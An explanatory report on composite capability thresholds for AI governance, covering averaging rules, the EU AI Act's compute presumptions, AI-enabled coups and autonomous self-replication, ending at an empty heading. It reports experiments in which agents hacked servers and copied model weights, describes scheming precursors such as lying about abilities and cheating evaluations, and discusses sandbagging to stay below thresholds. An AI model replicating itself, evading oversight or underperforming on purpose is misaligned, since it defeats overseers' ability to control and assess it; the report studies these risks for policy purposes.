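# Composite capability thresholds for broadly capable AI systems

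## How capability thresholds work, and how scores from several domains can be combined

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a duty when an AI model reaches it. The duty may be to run more tests, report to a government, tighten security, or hold back a release until safeguards are ready. AI companies began to publish such thresholds in September 2023, and laws in the European Union and several US states now use related triggers. Most of the companies' thresholds each concern one dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A composite threshold depends on combined performance in several domains, so it can apply to a model that is fairly good at many things but outstanding at none.

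*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the basic arrangement as an if-then commitment. If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model if they are not ready. The AI company Anthropic's first safety policy had this form. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause if it could not build adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The reasons for setting thresholds in advance are largely practical. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives two. Safeguards against biological or cyber misuse can need a lot of money and lead time, and safety decisions tend to become ad hoc without a threshold set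 beforehand.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A risk threshold sets a limit on harm directly, as a likelihood and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers in these industries can estimate risk from records of past failures, but there is no comparable record for advanced AI, so estimates of its risk remain unreliable.

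A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, which is one step earlier in the chain of causes than the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities easier to evaluate than risk, but only an imperfect proxy for it, because harm also depends on how many malicious people can use the model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. A compute threshold is based on something a step earlier still, the total number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is an example. Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it before training begins. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, that better algorithms keep making any fixed threshold out of date, and that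 compute figures don't account for how people distribute and adopt a model. The report, Koessler and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum all conclude that compute works best as a first filter that is easy to apply.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is too much. It then models how an AI model's abilities could lead to a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. It sets the capability threshold at about that level, though the estimate should inform the choice and not dictate it.

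Developers' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes in a comparison with aviation and nuclear power. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), without a stated likelihood or severity behind a capability threshold, it is harder to justify safeguards and decide how strong they should be. A company that sets its cyber and biology thresholds separately may also unintentionally accept far more risk in one domain than in the other. This matters for composite thresholds because anyone who adds a cyber score to a biology score has to assume how many points on one are equivalent to a point on the other.

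### The usual design: one line for each domain

According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The thresholds most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Each domain has its own threshold, and crossing any one of them triggers the company's obligations.

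Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets separate capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research together with misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). If a model reaches none of these levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable, reasoning that the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a severe harm.

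OpenAI sets two capability levels in each domain it tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In June 2025, as its models neared the High level for biology, OpenAI set out stronger safeguards and wider testing. In August 2026, it acted because of cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. That evidence, along with a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, led the company to slow its scaling and to pause one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The possible crossing in cybersecurity was enough to bring the strictest security rules into force for Astra, regardless of its capabilities in biology.

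The advantages of this design are that each threshold rests on a particular account of how harm would occur, nobody has to weigh one danger against another, and thresholds can be defined in words. For instance, OpenAI's High level for biology is meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known threat. Only two of the twelve companies, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method. The weakness is that a model just below every threshold triggers none of them. Google infers that risk is acceptable if a model reaches no threshold, but this holds only if the list of domains is complete and moderate abilities don't combine to cause serious harm.

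### Averaging, all-must-pass and counting

Combining domains requires numerical scores, so suppose that every model gets a score from 0 to 100 in each of n domains, written s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The any-one-domain rule compares the highest score with the threshold, or each score with its own threshold if the thresholds differ between domains.

An averaging rule compares a mean with the line. The three common means are:

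- Arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- Geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)
- Harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are equal when a model scores the same in every domain. When its scores are uneven, the arithmetic mean is the highest and the harmonic mean the lowest. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) treats all three as cases of one formula, ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p), which raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest single score. Lowering p therefore reduces how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. To avoid relying on one value of p, Fourati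 averages the result over every p from −1 to 1.

A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth. Even with this change, a model that scores 60 in four domains and zero in the fifth has an arithmetic mean of 48 but a geometric mean below 2.

Under an all-must-pass rule, the model triggers the duty only if every domain reaches its bar, whether the domains share one bar or each has its own. A counting rule requires at least k of n domains to reach the bar, so k = 1 gives the any-one-domain rule and k = n gives all-must-pass. Counting ignores how far each score is from the bar. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide to country rankings from the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, makes the same criticism of indicators that record only whether a country is above average, because they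 treat a country 300% above the mean the same as one 25% above it. Half marks keep slightly more detail. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a proposal for interpreting AI performance, scores each cognitive domain 0, 0.5 or 1 and combines the marks into a figure for generality.

Whether strength in one area should offset weakness in another depends on the intended use. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) gives the example of a law firm that uses AI to draft memos. The firm would not accept a citation to a case that cannot be found, however much of the law in the rest of the memo is correct. Reynolds allows that such trade-offs may be acceptable in a general description of a system.

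### An invented example

Two imaginary models are scored in five domains. Model A scores 60 in every domain. Model B scores 85 in one and 20 in the other four. The single-domain threshold is 80, and the composite rules all use equal weights and a cutoff of 50.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Who triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one domain at 80 | highest score 60 | highest score 85 | B |
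| Arithmetic mean at 50 | 60 | 33 | A |
| Geometric mean at 50 | 60 | 26.7 | A |
| Harmonic mean at 50 | 60 | 23.6 | A |
| All five domains at 50 | lowest score 60 | lowest score 20 | A |
| Three of five domains at 50 | 5 domains | 1 domain | A |

Every composite rule flags A but not B, the reverse of the usual single-domain rule. If the main danger is expert hacking and B's strong domain is hacking, the composite rules miss the dangerous model. The single-domain rule misses it if the danger comes from a system that can plan, write code, persuade people and manage money tolerably well all at once. A regulator could use both kinds of rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, raises the possibility of several thresholds, each sufficient by itself, with one on general capability and others on specific risks. This would catch both A and B.

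The means differ less here than they would in other uses. Fourati wants to avoid overstating progress towards human-level AI, so a lower score is the cautious choice. For a safety trigger, a higher score is the cautious choice. A law that uses a strict measure of general intelligence as its trigger is more lenient, because lower scores mean that fewer models face the duty.

### Four choices, and what would make a cutoff defensible

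Setting any composite threshold means choosing which domains to include, how much weight to give each, how to combine the scores, and where to put the cutoff.

Choosing which domains to include also means choosing weights. The OECD handbook warns that two indicators which measure nearly the same thing count it twice, so if two of five equally weighted domains were coding tests, coding would make up two-fifths of the total. The handbook regards all weights as value judgements, including equal ones. Reynolds adds that putting two scores on the same scale does not show that a five-point gain means the same improvement in both.

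The rule used to combine scores can greatly change the result. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) ranks ten countries on wellbeing using a range of methods. One country, with high income and almost no environmental performance, comes first under principal component analysis, which derives weights from how scores vary together. It comes last or nearly last under most methods that limit how much a high score in one area can offset a low score in another.

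The most important support for a cutoff is a link to harm. Karnofsky would reserve thresholds for abilities with a plausible route to very large damage, meaning a real chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. This standard is hard to meet for a single ability and harder for an average score, because a mean of 50 does not correspond to anything specific a model can do. Justifying the cutoff requires showing what harm models above it can cause that models below it cannot.

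A defensible cutoff should also give the same result when its inputs change slightly. In the invented example, a cutoff of 50 meets this standard, since Model B would reach that average only if its strong domain carried about 46% of the weight instead of 20%. A cutoff of 30 does not, because B triggers the duty with equal weights but escapes it if the strong domain's weight falls to 15%. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026), on ratings for positioning, navigation and timing systems, contains a practical version of this test. It draws many random sets of weights for seven categories, ranks the systems under each set, and counts how often the top-ranked system changes. Measurement error needs the same attention. In a constructed example from Reynolds, the law firm tolerates defects in up to 3% of memos and checks 200. If one memo is defective, the statistical upper bound on the defect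 rate is 2.35%, which passes. If two are defective, the bound is 3.11%, and the check doesn't settle whether the true rate is within the limit.

The combining rules also differ sharply in how well they resist gaming. A company that wants to keep Model A below 50 could let it underperform in one domain. Under all-must-pass, a drop from 60 to 49 in that domain is enough. The domain score must fall below 30 to bring the harmonic mean under 50, below about 24 for the geometric mean, and below 10 for the arithmetic mean. Under a three-of-five count, the company would have to hold down three domains. The model itself might also underperform on purpose. In 2025 OpenAI listed sandbagging, its term for intentional underperformance, among the abilities it was studying as possible sources of severe harm. Scores can also be too high if benchmark questions leak into the training data.

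A regulator still needs a reason to choose one cutoff over another. On the arithmetic mean, any cutoff above 33 and up to 60 separates Model A from Model B, so the two models give no reason to prefer 50 to 45 or 55. Reynolds has the law firm justify its 3% by the consequences and costs of the policies open to it, and a regulator could justify its cutoff by the costs of testing and the harm from a missed model. Karnofsky's "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run, could also provide evidence. One such test would have a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. If models below some composite score consistently failed such tests and models above it began to pass, that score would mark a change in what models can do, and a cutoff there would be better supported than one chosen because it is a round number.

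## Risks that depend on many capabilities at once

Supporters of a composite threshold have to link it to harm by describing a danger that comes from broad ability rather than one outstanding skill. Researchers have described two such dangers in some detail. In one, a few people use AI to take over a country. In the other, an AI model gets money and computers and copies itself without anyone's permission.

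### A small group seizing power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought begin with how people have seized power in the past. Someone who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to take control, officials to keep the state running, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan or change sides. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, but even then the rest of the army had to stand aside. Dictators depend on the same kinds of people to stay in power, so the need for cooperation limits what any small group can do.

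The argument then holds that AI could do these people's jobs. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could help a small group. A head of state or military commander could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. An AI company's leaders could secretly train systems to serve them, and those systems could pass security tests, enter the armed forces and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than everyone else.

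The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse or expose it. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 95% chance of going along with it and keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do so is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real conspirators watch one another and so don't decide independently. Still, the chance of refusal or exposure falls well before AI can do every job.

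Davidson and colleagues name weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence as domains critical for seizing power. None of these is enough alone. For example, a model that runs a ministry well may be useless to someone facing a hostile army. Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully assist with a coup, including rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest models for several independent parties. This gives a reason to set a threshold, but they attach no score or test to the list that would show when a system has reached it.

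How well the argument supports a composite threshold depends on how capable the AI has to be. Davidson and colleagues mostly have in mind systems that match or surpass top human experts in the domains they list. Such a model would be outstanding in several areas and should already have crossed single-domain thresholds. Replacing staff is less demanding. Guarding a building or processing permits takes reliable, ordinary competence, which a model could have across hundreds of jobs without being the best at any of them. Only this part of the argument calls for a composite threshold. It also suggests combining the scores by the share of necessary jobs that AI can do, which is close to a counting rule. An all-must-pass rule would not be met until AI could do the last job, and by then most of the check that human staff provide would be gone.

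### A model that spreads without permission

The other danger could arise without a human planning it. An AI agent might escape its developer's control, earn or steal money, acquire computers, copy itself onto them and keep running while people try to shut it down. METR treated this as a distinct threat in 2024 and called it rogue replication.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a benchmark called RepliBench (2025) that separately measures the abilities a model would need to copy itself. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas. These are obtaining resources, obtaining a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the copy on other computers, and staying there. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing from a cloud provider. Given ten tries at each task, Claude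 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. Allowing ten tries makes success much more likely. If the tries are independent, a model with a 7% chance on each one will succeed at least once about half the time.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 RepliBench evaluations, and that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the computers. AISI judged real-world success unlikely at that point, because the tasks were simplified and a real attempt would require several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

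RepliBench scores each ability separately, so it cannot show whether a model can combine them. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) tested a whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told AI agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model on it. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in 33% of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that anyone can download, also reached 33%. In a separate trial, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

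The conditions were easy, since each server had a single common flaw and no further defences. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of a downloadable Qwen model because they had no access to their own. None of the eight milestones the researchers tracked involved earning money, passing identity checks or staying hidden afterwards. The experiment also measured only whether a model can replicate when told to, not whether it would try to unprompted.

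In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small, cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading by themselves across household devices such as smart TVs, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. In simplified tests that left out some security steps, the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Reuters also reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, struggled to finish it. Air and colleagues had seen a 27-billion-parameter model finish a third of the time, so the result depends heavily on the set-up. The critics described in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) argue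 that the experiments do not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that spreading takes five independent steps and that a model has a 60% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If the model can notice its failures and try each step up to three times, it fails a step only when all three tries fail, so its chance at each step rises to 1 − 0.4^3, or 93.6%. Its chance of completing all five is then 0.936^5, or about 72%, roughly nine times as high, although the model is no more skilled than before.

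The model gets those extra tries only if no one notices a failure and stops it. If half of all failed attempts alert someone who stops the model for good, a fifth of attempts fail unnoticed and allow another try. The chance of success at each step is then 0.6 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04), or 74.4%, and the chance of finishing is about 23%.

A simple calculation supports treating moderate ability in every domain as a danger sign. If we read the scores of the two imaginary models from the previous section as percentage chances of success at each of five required steps, Model A has a 60% chance at every step, while Model B has an 85% chance at one and 20% at the others. With one try per step, A completes all five about 8% of the time and B about 0.14%. With three tries per step, A completes them about 72% of the time and B about 6%. A is much more worrying for risks that require success at every step,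 yet a single-domain threshold of 80 flags only B.

Modeling a dangerous task as a chain of independent steps also gives a reason to combine scores with the geometric mean. The chance of completing every step in one attempt is the geometric mean of the step chances, raised to the power of the number of steps. The geometric mean therefore ranks models exactly by how likely they are to complete the task. The arithmetic mean can misrank them because a model that is certain to succeed at four steps and certain to fail a fifth averages 80% but never completes the task.

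But the same arithmetic makes any particular cutoff hard to defend. To have an even chance of finishing five steps, a model needs a success rate of about 87% per try if it gets one try at each step, but only about 49% if it gets three. A regulator who does not know how many tries a real attempt would allow cannot tell which of those rates indicates danger. Test conditions also matter. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing during a test changes the ability that the test measures.

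Estimates that combine separate step scores can also be wrong if they assume the steps are independent. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at each step could finish the whole chain up to 60% of the time if the same circumstances make every step easy. With the same step scores, it might never finish if the steps tend to fail in different circumstances.

Experiments by Air and colleagues show how much separate capability scores can miss. One model, Qwen3.5-122B, took full control of the target server in 64% of runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. The biggest drop came when the agent that had broken in handed over to a second agent, which was supposed to do the copying. A composite score would be unlikely to include handovers as a domain, and better software around the model might fix the problem without improving the model. Two other models ranked in one order on hacking and the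 opposite order on replication. Qwen3.6-35B took control of the server in 81% of runs and made a working copy in 13%, while Qwen3.6-27B took control in 58% and made a copy in 33%. The researchers counted only 31 and 48 runs for these models, so chance may explain some of the gap.

Results on tests of whole sequences can also change quickly. In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic cyberattacks that require success at several stages. In 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. A composite score can indicate when to run such a test, but it is a poor substitute for one.

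### Tracking the skills that come first

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed watching for the smaller abilities that a dangerous one requires. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call these precursory capabilities and define them as skills necessary for a certain action. In their example, a thief robbing a vault needs to be able to open locks, which takes skill with tools, steady hands and knowledge of how locks work. At a more basic level, the thief has to be able to see or feel the vault. The idea draws on event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how one failure could lead to another.

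Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They illustrate this with scheming, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The earliest zone includes the system's ability to reason about itself and achieve goals. Later zones include understanding that people oversee it, seeing a need to undermine that oversight, and lying about its abilities. At the end, the system can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing. Under their proposal, developers would tell a government safety institute when they first found a precursor, before releasing the model. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) also proposes using precursors as triggers in company policies. A company that found one would pause unless it could make a solid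 case that the system was safe.

A list of the skills needed to cause a particular harm resembles a composite threshold built for that danger. Unlike a general average, it gives a reason for including some domains in the score and leaving out others. If every skill on the list is necessary, a model missing any one of them cannot cause the harm, so a model would have to pass on all of them to reach the threshold.

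The earliest skills are too common to be useful triggers. Capable models can already achieve many goals, so a duty triggered by those skills would apply to nearly all of them. It is also hard to be sure that a skill is necessary. Air and colleagues expected agents to copy model weights from the machine they started on, but some agents worked out that they could download the weights from a public website. In another part of the experiment, agents gained full control of a server in 94% of runs but logged in with stolen credentials in only 79%, because a flaw in the server offered a more direct way in. A rule that required skill at every expected step would have missed the runs in which agents skipped one.

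Pistillo accepts that experts may disagree about which precursors lead to catastrophe, and that a taxonomy would need frequent updates. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop, whereas Claude's replication rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. He suggests that companies first agree on a partial list through the Frontier Model Forum, and that standards bodies build on it later.

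### Would a single-domain threshold catch the model first?

The main objection to a composite threshold is that it would be redundant. A model good enough to help run a country or survive on the open internet would probably already be an excellent hacker or AI researcher, and developers commonly have thresholds for both abilities. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 suggests that one of these narrower thresholds can take effect while a model's broader dangers are still uncertain.

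Automated AI research is the strongest candidate for an early warning. A company whose models can do its research may soon have models that are strong at almost everything, and Davidson and colleagues expect this to help one project pull far ahead of the rest. For a takeover by insiders at a leading AI company, the research threshold would probably come first. This is less clear for a government that gradually fills its ministries and police with AI, because those jobs do not require a model that can do AI research.

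Whether hacking ability can serve as an early warning depends on how high its threshold is set. The agents in Air and colleagues' experiments had to break into servers before they could copy anything, so they would always have reached a low enough hacking threshold first. But those servers were easy targets. If the threshold is set at expert attacks on well-defended systems, a model could spread across badly defended ones without reaching it.

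A developer might also limit one ability without limiting the others. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, though further training might undo it. If similar methods worked on general models, a model could stay under the biology or hacking threshold and still do most other things well.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also removed or downgraded their replication thresholds, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic at first made replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, demoted it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from its thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. These policies no longer have a replication threshold to catch a replicating model that the hacking and research thresholds miss.

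The best reply to the objection is that even if a hacking threshold always came first, it could trigger the wrong duties. Safeguards against hacking mostly aim to stop thieves from stealing the model and customers from misusing it. They offer little protection against a chief executive or president who controls the safeguards. Audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the strongest models would help with that, but a company has no reason to introduce them just because its model has become good at hacking.

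The objection is correct in one case. If every domain uses the same scale and the same single-domain threshold, a composite cutoff at or above that threshold adds nothing, because a model cannot average 80 without scoring at least 80 in some domain. This holds for arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. The composite cutoff therefore has to be lower than the single-domain threshold to catch any model that the threshold misses. Lowering it further also catches more harmless models, and neither the coup argument nor the replication experiments yet show how low it should be.

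## The EU AI Act: presuming generality and high capability from training compute

The European Union's AI Act already attaches duties to broad ability, without requiring proof that a model is dangerous in a particular domain. A model that can do many different things is a general-purpose AI model. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model's abilities match those of the most advanced models, it is also a model "with systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act describes the abilities that define both categories in words, but in practice the European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, starts from training compute.

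### General-purpose models and the 10^23 line

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This resembles a rule that counts tasks, but the Act neither lists the tasks nor sets a minimum number. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a rough marker by treating models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts.

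The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a way to check this. The Commission judged that models and their uses vary too much for a precise list of capabilities, so it chose an indicative criterion. Training compute must exceed 10^23 FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. Language matters most because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

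The figure of 10^23 comes from the billion-parameter marker. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission compared this with eight widely used models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Some of these models meet only one of the two markers, such as the 3.8-billion-parameter model, which used less than 10^23 FLOP, and the 600-million-parameter model, which used more.

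Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that an earlier draft set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that several small models in its original sample, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

The guidelines apply the criterion to ten imaginary models, including these:

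| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Generates text but cannot do many tasks | 10^22 | No, too little compute | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Writes music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |
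| Models the weather | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |

Six of the ten examples meet the criterion but fail the definition because they can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission chose them to illustrate exceptions, so their share does not estimate how often the criterion is wrong. When training compute and range of tasks lead to different classifications, the range of tasks decides. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP therefore also counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. None of the ten examples is a model of this kind, although such models are harder for a regulator to find than narrow ones above the threshold.

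The Commission may eventually use benchmarks for this step. In October 2025 its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies by outside experts. One proposes a way to score a model's generality, and another proposes a way to measure high-impact capabilities.

### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

In the Act, systemic risk is risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The standard therefore rises whenever better models appear. The definition covers capability in general and does not mention weapons or hacking.

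Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. By the Commission's method of estimating compute, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach that total in about 23 days.

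A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. Developers book computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. They must then keep tracking it, because further training after release counts towards the same model's total and can take it past the threshold.

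Which computing counts toward the total can matter as much as where the threshold is set. Under the guidelines, a provider that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten must count the computing used to generate all 100. But a provider that trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model need not count the parent's training, so a capable model can stay below the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, one of the six studies, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the training would miss more than 99% of the computing.

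The guidelines also allow a 30% margin of error, so a provider that honestly reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have a model at the threshold. This error is small compared with the tenfold steps in which people debate thresholds, but it makes the threshold's exact position less meaningful.

### Contesting the presumption

Under Article 52, a provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute. The European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and advises providers to add details such as the model's size, its training methods and the tools it will use. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider has an easier case for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26.

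The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. Planned safeguards do not help, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission intends to refuse, the provider can see the file and respond to a draft decision. If it agrees, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also still designate the model by the other route.

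### Annex XIII, a composite test without a formula

The second route allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
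- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- reach, meaning impact on the EU market through wide use
- the number of registered end-users

This is a composite test in the ordinary sense, because the Commission reaches one decision from several kinds of evidence. But the annex has no weights, no rule for combining the criteria and no score at which designation follows. Its only numerical threshold is for market reach, one of the seven criteria. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

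Suppose a model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, has 12,000 business users and scores a little below the leading models on most benchmarks. The Commission could designate it because of its users and near-frontier scores, or decline to because of its compute and its gap to the leading models. Either decision would be consistent with the list. The Commission's discretion is limited by the requirement that a designated model have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities, and by its duty to give reasons that a court can review.

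Turning the annex into a formula would not be simple. Parameters, data and compute are nearly one measurement, since compute is roughly six times the product of the other two. If all seven criteria had equal weight, the scale of training would make up three-sevenths of the score, which is the double counting that the OECD handbook warns against. Two more criteria concern the number of users, so only the types of input and output and the evaluations deal directly with what a model can do. An unweighted list lets officials allow for this overlap case by case, but a company cannot work out in advance how its model will be classified.

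### The case for compute, and for raising the line

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk and outsiders can verify it. Erben and colleagues, whose team included Heim, make much the same case and add that compute tracks cost, so the duties fall on well-funded companies. They also report that training compute predicts performance aggregated over many tasks, though only weakly once developers refine models after the main training run, and that it does not reliably predict performance on any one task. Training compute is therefore closer to a proxy for an average score than to a test of ability in biology or hacking.

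Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. In their view, the threshold should cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which is few enough for a regulator to examine properly. This approach fits the wording of Article 3(64), but it bases the cutoff on the regulator's capacity rather than on harm. They acknowledge that the relationship between capability and systemic risk is still poorly understood.

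Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since the same ability then takes less compute, while limited staff and a society that has learned to cope with a given ability are reasons to raise it. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a threshold set at the frontier would be a tenth of the frontier's compute within 17 to 20 months. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute.

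Erben and colleagues are also concerned that companies will report their compute incorrectly. Developers can estimate compute from the chips they used and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and its data. Among 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues want providers to report both estimates and regulators to use the geometric mean. A large gap between the two, or a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, would prompt further checks. The Commission took a lighter approach and lets providers choose one method.

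### Counting users

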